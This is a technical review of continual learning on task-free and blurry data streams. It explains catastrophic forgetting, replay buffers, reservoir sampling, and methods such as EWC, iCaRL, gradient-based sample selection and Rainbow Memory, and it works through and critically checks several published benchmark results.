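# Continual learning without task boundaries: blurry and task-free data streams and the replay methods that cope with them

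## Learning from a stream whose task boundaries are hidden or overlap

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in sequence and change in kind along the way, with the aim of keeping what the model learned earlier. When neural networks train on something new, they tend to lose what they knew before, quickly and almost completely, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Most experiments on it split a dataset into separate tasks and tell the learner where each task begins. Streams outside the laboratory seldom have such marked boundaries. Old classes come back, and new ones appear a few examples at a time. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Aljundi, 2019), a doctoral thesis, starts with marked task boundaries and moves on to streams that have none.

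### Forgetting, and the buffer that limits it

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) gives the example of a network that trains first on pictures of pianos and guitars, and later on saxophones and violins. During the first task, gradient descent moves the weights to values that separate pianos from guitars. During the second, every gradient comes from saxophones and violins, and the loss doesn't include errors on the earlier instruments. The weights move away from their earlier values, and training lowers the outputs for "piano" and "guitar" because neither is ever the right answer. Soon the network labels a piano as a saxophone or a violin. The same network learns all four instruments if they are shuffled together, so a lack of capacity doesn't cause the forgetting. In the 1980s some researchers hoped that the many small weight changes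 would mostly cancel out, but experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed otherwise.

In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each and trained an image classifier for 50 passes over each task in turn. With no protection against forgetting, the classifier ended at 19.6% accuracy, compared with 92.2% when trained on all ten classes together. The last task holds a fifth of the test images, so a network would score about 19.6% if it got nearly all the images in the two newest classes right and all the others wrong.

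That experiment is an instance of class-incremental learning, in which the model must choose among all the classes it has met so far without being told which task a test image comes from. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) sets three requirements for it: the learner trains on a stream in which classes appear at different times, it can classify all classes seen so far at any moment, and its memory and computation stay bounded or grow very slowly. The last requirement rules out storing everything and retraining. An easier variant, task-incremental learning, supplies the task label at test time, so the network only has to choose among that task's classes, such as piano and guitar. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) ranks it as the easiest of its settings. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since the same unprotected network reaches 61.0% when given the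 label, though guessing would already give 50%.

The most common remedy is a buffer, a fixed store of K past examples. Experience replay (ER) mixes buffered examples into each training batch, often in equal number with new ones, and minimises the sum of the losses on both. The network therefore continues to train on pianos while it learns violins. On the CIFAR-10 stream, Buzzega and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 44.8% for ER with K = 200, 57.7% with K = 500 and 82.5% with K = 5,120. Storing 500 images, one percent of the training set, triples the accuracy reached without a buffer.

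### Three conditions that papers run together

A task is a stretch of the stream that experimenters treat as one unit, usually because certain classes dominate it. A task boundary is the point where one task ends and the next begins. Work on more realistic streams departs from this setup in three ways.

- The boundary goes unannounced. The learner gets no signal about which task an example belongs to or when the task changes. This is task-free learning.
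- Tasks overlap, which makes the boundary blurry. They share examples or classes, and the blur level M is the percentage of a task's examples that come from other tasks' classes.
- Data pass once. In online training the learner sees each incoming example a single time unless the buffer keeps it, whereas offline training allows many passes over a whole task.

A formula from van de Ven and colleagues helps to keep these apart. In slightly simplified notation, the n-th example is a draw from a mixture of tasks,

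$$x_n \sim \sum_t \pi_t(n)\, D_t ,$$

where $D_t$ is the data distribution of task t and $\pi_t(n)$ is the chance that example n comes from it. Disjoint tasks are tasks that share no classes; when they follow one another abruptly, one $\pi_t$ equals 1 and the rest equal 0 until the switch. Overlap is a fact about $\pi$. Whether the learner receives t along with $x_n$ is a separate matter, and so is the number of gradient steps it may take on $x_n$.

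Papers use the same terms for different properties. Van de Ven and colleagues use "task-free" for streams whose task probabilities $\pi$ change gradually. Koh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on Class Incremental Blurry Task Configuration with Anytime Inference*, use it for learners that get no task identity during training, which is the sense used here. They also found two meanings of "online": some papers mean that each example trains the model once, others that only one or a few examples arrive at a time. The first meaning lets a learner store a whole task, which is close to offline training. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) combines several properties, testing "task-free online" learning on a stream in which some classes also appear in more than one task.

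Hidden boundaries, a single pass over the data and overlapping tasks can each occur without the other two. Buzzega and colleagues ran their method without any boundary signal on disjoint CIFAR-10 tasks, with 50 passes over each, so hidden boundaries were the only complication. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) allowed one look at each example but identified every task. As Koh and colleagues describe it, Rainbow Memory (2021) does most of its training at the end of each task, on tasks that overlap. It therefore needs to know where each task ends, and if it may also make several passes over each task, overlap is the only complication left. In *GDumb*, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania sorted the methods of their day by these assumptions and found only one, gradient-based sample selection, whose design did not assume disjoint tasks.

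When Buzzega and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with one pass per task, the accuracy of ER with K = 500 fell from 57.7% to 45.2%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean more forgetting, because accuracy also fell, from 92.2% to 56.7%, when the network trained on all classes together and had nothing to forget. A single pass leaves this network undertrained whatever the order of the data. If an experiment imposes both overlap and a single pass, its results therefore can't show which of them lowered accuracy.

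### What methods use a boundary for

In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) observe that the experimenter divides a stream into tasks, which are not inherent in it, and that some methods change what they optimise at the task boundaries. Those methods differ considerably in what they do at a boundary.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the boundary to decide which weights matter. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, train on task A, store the value $a_i$ that each weight $w_i$ has reached, and then train on task B by minimising

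$$\text{loss on B} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2 .$$

The penalty acts as a spring on each weight. Its stiffness $F_i$ is the weight's entry in the Fisher information matrix, roughly the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood, which is large where a small change would hurt task A. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much task A matters relative to task B. In the EWC paper's tests on handwritten digits, giving every weight the same stiffness protected A but left too little room to learn B. EWC needs the task boundary to determine which data belong to A and when to treat the weights as a solution to it. Without it, a snapshot at an arbitrary moment may tie the network to half-learned weights, with importance values that come from a mixture of tasks. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, a 2025 paper devoted to these importance values, still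 writes the penalty in terms of "old" and "new" data.

In class-incremental learning, online EWC, a version that keeps one running penalty, scored 19.5% on the CIFAR-10 stream even with every boundary supplied. This was no better than using no protection, so hiding the boundaries could do little to lower its accuracy. Online EWC did help when the classes stayed fixed and only the input changed. On digits whose pixels are shuffled differently in each task, it reached 75.8%, compared with 40.7% without protection.

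Distillation trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network, called the teacher. Here the teacher is an earlier version of the same network, and distillation methods use the task boundary to choose which version. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) runs the current network on the new task's images before training starts, records its outputs, and penalises departures from them. Just before an update, iCaRL records the network's outputs for the old classes on both new and stored images. During the update, it trains the new classes on their true labels and the old classes on the recorded outputs. Without a boundary, there is no obvious time to record the outputs, because a version from too early has not learned the latest classes and one from too late has already begun to forget older ones.

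iCaRL also fills its buffer at the boundary. With t classes seen so far, each gets K/t places. For a new class the method picks images one at a time, always the one that brings the average of the picked images' features closest to the average over the whole class. Rebuffi and colleagues run this selection once per class, when the class first appears and all its training data are at hand. Overlap undermines that. Every task then has major classes, the ones assigned to it, and minor classes that show up in small numbers. A class that first arrives as ten stray examples would have its stored images chosen from those ten, and the bulk of its data would come too late to be considered.

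Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) divides its buffer by task and constrains each update so that it does not increase the loss on any earlier task's stored examples. It therefore needs a task label for each example. Buzzega and colleagues point out that task labels and task boundaries are equivalent as long as tasks never repeat, since a learner that knows the boundaries can number the tasks by counting them. If a task returns, counting gives it a new number, so the boundaries no longer provide the correct label.

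Bias correction (BiC) relies on the boundary to separate new classes from old ones. Replay batches usually contain many more examples of new classes, so the classifier favours them; the survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) shows larger weights and biases in the final layer for the most recent tasks. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) corrects this by leaving the score $o_k$ of each old class unchanged and replacing that of each new class with $\alpha o_k + \beta$. The two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, are shared by all new classes and fitted on a small validation set while the rest of the network stays frozen. *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) describes this fitting as taking place at the end of each training session, but a continuous stream has no sessions. When tasks overlap, the stream may not have distinct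 "new classes" either. A class can be minor in the opening task, major in the middle of the stream and minor again later, which makes it unclear which classes the shared correction should apply to.

Some methods give each task its own parameters. Progressive Neural Networks add a whole network per task, while PackNet and Hard Attention to the Task reserve parts of a shared network. These methods need a signal when a task ends so that they can protect its parameters from later updates, and they need the task label at test time to select the right parameters.

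Buzzega and colleagues collected these dependencies in a compatibility table covering sixteen methods, BiC not among them. Its content, with the reasons from their appendix, comes to this:

| Method | What it does at a boundary | Runs without boundaries | Runs without a task label at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Neural Networks, PackNet, Hard Attention to the Task | Adds or reserves parameters | No | No |
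| Online EWC, Synaptic Intelligence | Takes a snapshot of the weights to anchor the important ones | No | Yes |
| LwF | Records the old network's answers on new data | No | No |
| iCaRL | Appoints a teacher, selects stored images | No | Yes |
| Function Distance Regularization | Records outputs for later replay | No | Yes |
| Hindsight Anchor Learning | Builds synthetic examples of the finished task | No | Yes |
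| GEM | Files stored examples by task | No | Yes |
| A-GEM (a cheaper GEM with one constraint for the whole buffer) | Nothing, once reservoir sampling fills its buffer | Yes | Yes |
| ER, Meta-Experience Replay, gradient-based sample selection, Dark Experience Replay and its variant DER++ | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

The table also has a row for constant memory, a requirement that only the methods with separate parameters for each task fail to meet. Dark Experience Replay, the method the paper proposes, adds a loss term to replay that penalizes the network for departing from its earlier outputs, which it records as examples arrive.

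A "yes" in this table indicates only that a method is compatible with the setting. A-GEM has a "yes" but reached only 22.7% on the CIFAR-10 stream with K = 500. Meta-Experience Replay also has one, but Buzzega and colleagues left it out of that experiment because it would have needed about 300 hours, compared with two and a half for their own method. Task boundaries can also help the methods that use them. With K = 200, iCaRL beat ER by 49.0% to 44.8%, which Buzzega and colleagues attributed to its selection rule, which guarantees every class an equal share of a small buffer. With K = 500, however, ER was ten points ahead.

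### Reservoir sampling

Experience replay (ER) can work without task boundaries only if it can update its buffer without them. Reservoir sampling is the usual way to do this. It gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, without knowing how long the stream will be.

1. Put the first K examples into the K slots.
2. When the n-th example arrives, with n greater than K, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
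3. If the number is K or less, overwrite the slot with that number. Otherwise discard the new example.

The n-th example enters a full buffer of K examples with probability K/n and replaces a random stored one. This keeps all examples seen so far equally likely to be in the buffer. Suppose that after n examples, each is in the buffer with probability K/n. The next example enters with probability K/(n+1) and, if it does, replaces any given stored example with probability 1/K. A stored example therefore stays with probability 1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1). Each earlier example is then in the buffer with probability K/n × n/(n+1) = K/(n+1), the same as the new example.

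Suppose a stream has five disjoint tasks of 1,000 examples each, and the buffer holds K = 500 examples. The first 500 examples are all stored. Example 1,000 enters with probability 1/2, example 2,000 with probability 1/4, and example 5,000 with probability 1/10. At the end of the stream, each example has a 1-in-10 chance of being in the buffer, so the expected number from each task is 100, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. Fewer examples enter from late tasks than from early ones, but fewer of them are overwritten. About 112 examples of the fifth task enter, and on average 12 of those are overwritten before the stream ends.

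Now blur the stream. Let M = 10, so that each task gives up 100 of its examples and the other four tasks receive 25 each. Every class still has as many examples as before; they merely arrive at different times. Reservoir sampling ignores arrival time in the long run, and so the expected class make-up of the final buffer does not change. Along the way it does:

| Expected examples in the buffer | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 | After task 5 |
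|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of task 1, disjoint | 500 | 250 | 167 | 125 | 100 |
| Classes of task 1, M = 10 | 450 | 231 | 158 | 122 | 100 |
| Classes of task 5, disjoint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Classes of task 5, M = 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 100 |

So the class balance of the final reservoir cannot explain why a method does better or worse on a blurred stream. Differences in the training batches are a more likely cause. Blurring puts old classes back into the incoming data, which provides some replay without drawing on the buffer, and it introduces future classes early.

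When every example has an equal chance of being stored, a class that makes up 1% of the stream will make up about 1% of the buffer. A very small buffer can also miss a class entirely. With ten equally common classes and K = 20 in the stream above, each class has a 12% chance of having no stored example at the end. Buzzega and colleagues saw ER weaken for this reason when the buffer was tiny. The sampler in *GDumb* avoids both problems by evicting from whichever class has the most stored examples. It needs class labels, which the learner already has, but not task boundaries.

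### Final accuracy and the forgetting measure

Let $a_{t,j}$ be the test accuracy on task j after the learner has finished task t, with T tasks in all. Final accuracy A is test accuracy over all classes once the whole stream has gone by; with equal test sets per task it is the plain average below. The forgetting measure F is the average drop from the best accurac­y once reached on a task to its accuracy at the end:

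$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t}\, a_{t,j} - a_{T,j}\Big).$$

On the CIFAR-10 stream, the network with no protection against forgetting learned each task almost perfectly but retained only the last one, finishing with 19.6% accuracy and 96.4 points of forgetting.

A network can show low forgetting on a task because it never learned the task. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of a rigid model that scores 100% on the first of two tasks and 0% on the second. It has forgotten nothing, but its average score is 50%, the same as that of a model that learned the second task and forgot the first. Buzzega and colleagues note that a method can easily produce this effect by penalizing change more heavily.

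Their own results contain a milder case. With K = 500, ER forgot 45.4 points and iCaRL only 25.7, yet ER finished at 57.7% and iCaRL at 47.6%. If the last task is at its best when the stream ends, the average of the best accuracies per task is A + (T−1)F/T, where A is the final average accuracy, F is forgetting and T is the number of tasks. This average is about 94% for ER and 68% for iCaRL, so iCaRL forgot less largely because it had learned less. Ranking the two by forgetting alone would favor iCaRL, even though it classifies fewer images correctly.

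The forgetting measure has another weakness on these streams because its formula is defined over tasks. Prabhu and colleagues warned that it breaks down once classes mix across boundaries. Computing the drop in accuracy for each class helps, but the result still depends on when the tests take place. Korte and colleagues argue that if a learner ignores the boundaries, moving them should change its reported forgetting but not its accuracy. Two laboratories could therefore run the same ER on the same stream and report different amounts of forgetting because they placed the boundaries differently. Anytime accuracy, which Koh and colleagues compute by averaging frequent tests over the whole stream, doesn't require boundaries. Neither does final accuracy, which is measured at the end of the stream.

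## Swapping a tenth of each task: gradient-based sample selection, 2019

In *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019) ran an early test on blurred boundaries, using about the simplest construction possible. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each, kept 90% of every task's examples in place and swapped the other 10% at random with examples from the other tasks, so the blur level M is 10. The learner gets no task labels and no signal at the boundaries. It sees the data once, in batches of ten, and takes one to five gradient steps on each batch.

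It was meant to test gradient-based sample selection (GSS), which chooses which examples to store without using task information or assuming that the stream is balanced.

### Rehearsal outside the buffer

Each task has 1,000 training examples. After the swap, about 25 of them come from each of the other four tasks, if those contribute equal shares. (The swap is random, so the actual number would typically be off by four or so.)

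About 25 new images of task 1's two classes appear in the stream during each of tasks 2 to 5, so by the end the network has trained on roughly 100 images of those classes that arrived after task 1 was over. These images act as rehearsal outside the buffer, and they are new to the network, whereas it can memorise the few stored images it replays repeatedly.

But only 25 of the 1,000 images come from task 1, or about one in every four batches. A learner that replays ten stored images per step from an evenly filled buffer trains on two task 1 images at each step, eight times as many.

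The swap also works forwards: about 100 images of task 5's classes arrive before task 5 begins.

### From old losses to diverse gradients

GSS starts from a strict requirement: learn the new example without raising the loss on any earlier one. Write $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\ell_i(\theta)$ for its loss on example i. At example t the learner should solve

$$\min_\theta\ \ell_t(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_i(\theta) \le \ell_i(\theta_{t-1}) \ \text{ for every } i < t .$$

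GEM imposes this kind of constraint task by task. GSS imposes it example by example, which is why it can do without task labels.

For a small step, each constraint becomes a condition on gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new example's loss and $g_i$ the gradient of an old one's. A step of size $\eta$ along $-g$ changes the old loss by about $-\eta\langle g, g_i\rangle$. The old loss doesn't rise, to first order, as long as

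$$\langle g, g_i\rangle \ge 0 ,$$

which means that the two gradients are at most 90 degrees apart.

Each such condition permits half of all possible directions for $g$. Together, the conditions from all past examples leave a cone of permitted directions. The learner can't keep every condition, because their number grows with the stream, so it keeps only those from the K examples in its buffer. Dropping a condition never removes permitted directions, so the buffer's cone always contains the full cone. The extra directions are updates that harm no buffered example but harm at least one discarded example. To bring the buffer's cone as close as possible to the full one, the learner should choose the K examples whose cone is smallest.

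The natural measure of a cone's size is its solid angle, the part of the unit sphere that it covers. In many dimensions this has no convenient formula, but two dimensions show what matters. If two stored gradients lie 30 degrees apart, the permitted directions span 150 degrees. If they lie 120 degrees apart, only 60 degrees remain. Gradients that point in different directions make a small cone, so Aljundi and colleagues replaced the solid angle with the sum of cosine similarities over all pairs in the buffer:

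$$\min_{\text{buffer}}\ \sum_{i,j}\frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|} .$$

The variance of the normalised gradients equals 1 minus this sum divided by K², so minimising the sum is the same as storing examples whose gradients are as diverse as possible.

Replacing the solid angle with a sum of cosines is exact only in two dimensions. For higher dimensions, Aljundi's thesis compares the sum with solid angles estimated from a billion random draws and finds that the two rise and fall together. The comparison used random vectors, though, and the gradients of a trained network are far from random.

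The paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers questioned this chain of approximations. One asked what happens when no permitted direction exists. Two nearly identical images with different labels, one of them wrong, have almost opposite gradients, so together they rule out nearly every update direction. A rule that looks for the smallest cone would tend to select that pair. The worry is reasonable, since Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, had a similar problem with a selector that favours examples predicted badly by a model fitted to the buffer. The selector collected outliers until they added a second criterion, which tests whether a model can predict the example after training on it.

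GSS doesn't enforce the constraints during training either. Projecting every update into the cone takes too much computation when the buffer is large, so the method uses the geometry only to pick examples, then trains on them with ordinary experience replay. The thesis compared replay with strict constraints on disjoint tasks from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 200 examples per task. With K = 100, replay reached 71.3% and strict constraints reached 76.3%. Replay with K = 200 reached 78.9%, so storing more examples can make up the difference if there is enough memory.

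### Two ways to fill the buffer

The direct version of GSS collects incoming examples in a small temporary store. When that is full, it pools them with the buffer, computes a gradient for every example in the pool, and arranges the pairwise cosines in a matrix G. It then looks for a vector s of zeros and ones, with a one for each example to keep:

$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\, s^\top G\, s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m s_m = K,\quad s_m \in \{0,1\}.$$

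This is an integer quadratic program, and the version that solves it is called GSS-IQP. The learner has to recompute all those gradients at each selection, and the solving time grows polynomially with the buffer size. Aljundi and colleagues ran GSS-IQP only with small buffers.

GSS-Greedy replaces the program with a score for each stored example. For every incoming example it does the following.

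1. Compute the example's gradient, and the gradients of n examples drawn at random from the buffer.
2. Set the score c to the largest cosine between the new gradient and those n, plus 1. Scores run from 0 (opposite to everything sampled) to 2 (a duplicate).
3. If the buffer still has room, store the example with its score.
4. If the buffer is full and c is 1 or more, discard the example. Otherwise draw a stored example i as the candidate for removal, with probability proportional to its score $c_i$.
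5. Replace the candidate with probability $c_i/(c_i + c)$.

Suppose a full buffer holds three examples with scores 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6. A new example arrives, and its cosines with the sampled gradients are −0.6, −0.3 and −0.2. The largest is −0.2, so c = 0.8 and the example remains eligible for the buffer. The stored scores add up to 3.2, so the stored examples have chances of 12.5%, 37.5% and 50% of becoming the candidate for replacement. If the third is drawn, the new example replaces it with probability 1.6/(1.6 + 0.8), or two thirds. If the first is drawn, the probability is only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. Overall, the new example has a 60% chance of entering the buffer. If its largest cosine had been +0.1, it would have been rejected.

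Once the buffer is full, the severe cut-off in step 4 admits an example only if its gradient points away from those of all n examples it is compared with. After reading the authors' reply, one NeurIPS reviewer remarked that performance fell as n grew, even though a larger n ought to give a better estimate of how unusual an example is. The cut-off may be the reason, because the maximum similarity is higher over more comparisons, so fewer new examples pass and the buffer hardly changes.

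GSS-Greedy needs n + 1 gradients per example, while reservoir sampling needs one random number, so the thesis's claim that the two are equally efficient is hard to accept. When Buzzega and colleagues timed replay methods on CIFAR-10, GSS processed 0.73 examples per second and DER++ processed 3.71, and they judged GSS barely viable in practice.

### The same average, spread differently

Aljundi and colleagues compared both versions of GSS with three other selection rules on the blurred stream at K = 500. One rule keeps examples at random. The other two cluster the examples, either by their gradients or by their features (the activations in the network's last layer before classification), and store the cluster centres. The table gives test accuracy in percent on each task's classes at the end of the stream, and the average reported in the paper.

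| Selection rule | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3.45 | 9.85 | 54.67 | 78.76 | 29.0 |
| GSS-IQP | 9.38 | 11.33 | 17.05 | 30.84 | 79.53 | 29.6 |
| GSS-Greedy | 34.2 | 11.14 | 14.96 | 20.25 | 67.5 | 29.6 |
| Gradient clustering | 2.43 | 16.75 | 9.09 | 20.71 | 77.98 | 25.0 |
| Feature clustering | 2.95 | 5.09 | 6.06 | 38.16 | 78.14 | 26.0 |

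The results show no clear difference between random selection and the two versions of GSS, although the thesis concludes that both versions outperform the other rules. Their average accuracy is reported as 0.6 points higher than random selection's, but this lead may be overstated. The five scores printed for random selection average 29.3, not 29.0, which halves the lead. The results are means over three random seeds with no error bars, an omission that the NeurIPS reviewers criticised. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone makes an accuracy near 29% uncertain by almost half a point, before any variation between training runs.

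The three methods tie despite very different scores on individual tasks. Random selection gets 91% of its total score from the last two tasks and gets nothing right on the first. Compared with random selection, GSS-Greedy gains 34.2 points on task 1 and loses 34.4 on task 4. GSS-IQP does better than random selection on the first three tasks, worse on task 4, and about the same on the last. GSS-Greedy is preferable when the early classes matter, though its accuracy is still far from even across tasks. Guessing uniformly among ten classes would score 10% on every task. Both versions of GSS are only about a point above that on task 2, and GSS-IQP's 9.38% on task 1 is below it.

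GSS-Greedy may do particularly well on the first task because of how the buffer fills, although the paper doesn't test this. The first 500 examples enter the buffer without any comparison, and on this stream nearly all of them belong to task 1. Later examples can replace them only if they pass the cut-off and are then selected in a draw.

### What the random baseline stores

In the "random" baseline, the learner adds each new batch to the buffer, then discards randomly chosen examples until K remain. Almost all of each batch gets in, however long the stream has been running. This differs from reservoir sampling, which admits new examples less and less often.

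With batches of ten and K = 1,000, a stored example has a 1,000/1,010 chance of staying in the buffer at each update. Aljundi and colleagues' disjoint CIFAR-10 stream has 2,000 examples per task, or 200 batches, so the chance of staying through a whole task is about 14%. The last task should therefore end up with around 863 of the 1,000 slots.

The same arithmetic gives the expected contents for every task and for the blurred stream, where K = 500 and each task has 100 batches.

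| Classes of | Expected images, disjoint (K = 1,000) | Accuracy, disjoint | Expected images, M = 10 (K = 500) | Accuracy, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 0.49 | 13 | 3.45 |
| Task 3 | 16 | 5.68 | 20 | 9.85 |
| Task 4 | 118 | 52.18 | 65 | 54.67 |
| Task 5 | 863 | 84.96 | 390 | 78.76 |

A reservoir would hold 200 images per task in the disjoint case and 100 in the blurred one. Under random selection, accuracy closely follows the contents of the buffer. The buffer had many recent images of task 4's classes, which probably explains why random selection beat every other method on that task, a result one reviewer had asked about.

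The table also shows that a 10% overlap achieves little by itself. Blurring raises the expected number of images of task 1's classes in the final buffer from less than one to 13, because they keep arriving during later tasks. About 25 more arrive in the stream during the final task. The network still classified none of task 1's test images correctly.

So a comparison with this baseline mostly shows the value of keeping old examples instead of filling the buffer with recent ones. On disjoint MNIST with K = 300, random selection reached 37.5% and GSS-Greedy 82.6%, but clustering by features, which uses no gradients, reached 75.8%. On permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels differently, both clustering rules did slightly better than GSS.

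### Does the overlap reduce forgetting?

Aljundi and colleagues say that forgetting is less severe on the blurred stream because the tasks are not disjoint. They also use this claim to justify the smaller buffer, which made GSS-IQP feasible to run. The claim is plausible, but their results can't establish it.

The disjoint run used 2,000 examples per task and a buffer of K = 1,000, and the blurred run used half of each. From the first to the second, the average rose from 28.6 to 29.0 for random selection and from 22.5 to 25.0 for gradient clustering, but fell from 26.7 to 26.0 for feature clustering and from 33.56 to 29.6 for GSS-Greedy. Because the overlap, the amount of data and the buffer size all changed at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap. The overlap may explain the rises, which came despite less data and storage, but GSS-Greedy's fall may mean that the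 overlap did not make up for the missing data.

A second obstacle is that measuring forgetting requires each task's best earlier accuracy, but both tables give only final accuracy. A score of 14.96% on task 3 could therefore come from forgetting or from weak learning in a single pass.

An earlier experiment in *Selfless Sequential Learning* (2018), which the thesis cites as a similar setting, does measure a drop. It trained a network on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 in ten stages. At each stage, two thirds of the samples came from a group of ten classes and one third from all the rest, so M is about 33. There was no buffer. A network without protection against forgetting averaged 69.20% on the groups when each was tested right after its stage, and 65.15% at the end of training. Four points is very little for an unprotected network, and the paper concludes that forgetting is milder without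 hard boundaries. However, its comparison with a disjoint experiment is flawed, because the disjoint version gave each task a separate output layer while the blurred version used one shared layer. The small drop is still evidence that a network can retain a lot when a third of its data come from other classes. It is weaker evidence about swapping a tenth, and in the 2019 results, a tenth left random selection with nothing on task 1.

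A clean test would hold the number of examples and K fixed and change only M.

### GSS against a true reservoir

Aljundi and colleagues did compare GSS with real reservoir sampling, but on a different kind of stream. They used five disjoint MNIST tasks, one with 2,000 examples and the others with 200 each. Each task was the long one in one of five streams, all with K = 300. Accuracy is in percent.

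| Long task | Reservoir | GSS-IQP | GSS-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 |
| Second | 69.4 | 76.2 | 78.5 |
| Third | 66.8 | 79.06 | 81.5 |
| Fourth | 69.1 | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| Fifth | 76.6 | 74.7 | 79.1 |
| Average | 69.12 | 76.49 | 77.96 |

This is much better evidence for GSS than the blurred test. A reservoir stores examples in proportion to the stream, so the long task takes about 214 of the 300 slots and each short one about 21. New examples from the long task soon resemble those already stored, so GSS tends to add few more of them. GSS-Greedy leads on every stream, by 8.8 points on average.

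Reservoir sampling comes closest when the long task is last, and it beats GSS-IQP in that case. Its buffer holds about 75 images of each short task before the long one begins, and those numbers shrink only gradually. If the long task comes first, the short tasks never get more than about 27 slots each. The harm from imbalance therefore depends on when the common classes arrive as well as on how common they are.

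The tasks in these streams do not overlap. The blurred CIFAR-10 stream is balanced, so it does not expose the weakness of reservoir sampling that GSS exploits in these streams. The 2019 experiments do not compare GSS with a reservoir on blurred data.

Even on imbalanced streams, the advantage looks less secure than the table suggests. The thesis calls the greedy version immune to imbalance. Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, tested it on a stream of five MNIST classes, the rarest with only 51 images, and found that GSS-Greedy's 1,000 stored images mirrored the stream much as a reservoir's did. Their own method, like the sampler in *GDumb*, makes room for rarer classes by evicting from the most numerous one, and it kept all 51 rare images. Buffer contents are a different measure from accuracy, so this doesn't overturn the 2019 result, but it shows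 that diverse gradients don't guarantee balanced classes. If class balance is the aim and the labels are available, counting them is simpler and takes far less computation.

Sun and colleagues identified a further problem with timing. A selector that favors unusual examples finds most of them just after the data change, so it discards old examples at the start of a new task, when many more new ones are still to come. To isolate the effect, they replaced a fixed number of stored CIFAR-10 images at set times within each task and found that early replacement lowered final accuracy. They blamed this effect for the weakness of their own greedy selector, but GSS-Greedy should have the same fault, since the first images of a new class are the most likely to pass its cut-off. Their remedy was to use ordinary reservoir sampling but admit only informative examples. It matched a plain reservoir on balanced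 streams and held up better as one task became up to 30 times as frequent as the rest.

Later methods have likewise tended to add diversity to a reservoir instead of replacing it. Two systems that predict vehicle movements, *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) and *H2C* (2025), each keep two buffers, one filled by reservoir sampling and one by a rule that favours diverse gradients. The reservoir preserves the proportions of the traffic data, and the second buffer makes room for unusual situations. For online continual learning in general, *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) still describes reservoir sampling as the standard, with GSS among the alternatives.

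## Raising the overlap from 0 to 30 percent: Rainbow Memory, 2021

The 2019 swap changed the amount of data and the buffer size along with the overlap, so it could not show how much overlap alone reduces forgetting. *Rainbow Memory* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) kept the data and buffer size fixed, using the full CIFAR-10 training set and K = 500, and set the blur level M to 0, 10 and 30. Every method ran both online and offline, so the results also separate the effect of overlap from that of a single pass.

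### The Blurry-M stream

In a Blurry-M stream, every class is major in exactly one task. The major classes supply (100 − M)% of a task's examples, and all the other classes share the remaining M% equally. With n examples per class and T tasks of equal size, a class has

$$n\Big(1-\frac{M}{100}\Big)\ \text{examples in its own task and}\ \ \frac{nM}{100\,(T-1)}\ \text{in each other task.}$$

Bang and colleagues split CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, into five tasks with two major classes each. At M = 10, a class has 4,500 images in its own task and 125 in each of the other four. Each task of 10,000 images then has 9,000 from its two major classes and 1,000 from the eight minor ones. At M = 30, a class has 3,500 images in its own task and 375 in each of the others. At M = 80, each class would be spread equally across the tasks, as in an ordinary shuffled dataset, so M = 30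 is more than a third of the way there.

When M is above zero, every class appears in the first task, and only the class frequencies change after that. On a disjoint stream, Bang and colleagues test only the classes seen so far, and accuracy tends to fall as classes accumulate. On a blurred stream, they test all ten classes from the first task on, and their supplement shows accuracy rising over the tasks at M = 10 and staying flatter at M = 30. Mid-stream scores are therefore not comparable across blur levels, but final accuracy is, because it covers all ten classes at every level.

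### GDumb: no training on the stream

GDumb, short for "greedy sampler and dumb learner", is a deliberately crude method that Prabhu and colleagues built to test how much progress the field had made. Its sampler divides the buffer's K slots equally among the classes seen so far. It stores an incoming example if the class is new or below its quota, and if the buffer is full, the example replaces a random one from the class with the most stored examples. GDumb doesn't train a network while the stream runs. When someone wants predictions, it trains one from scratch on the stored examples alone.

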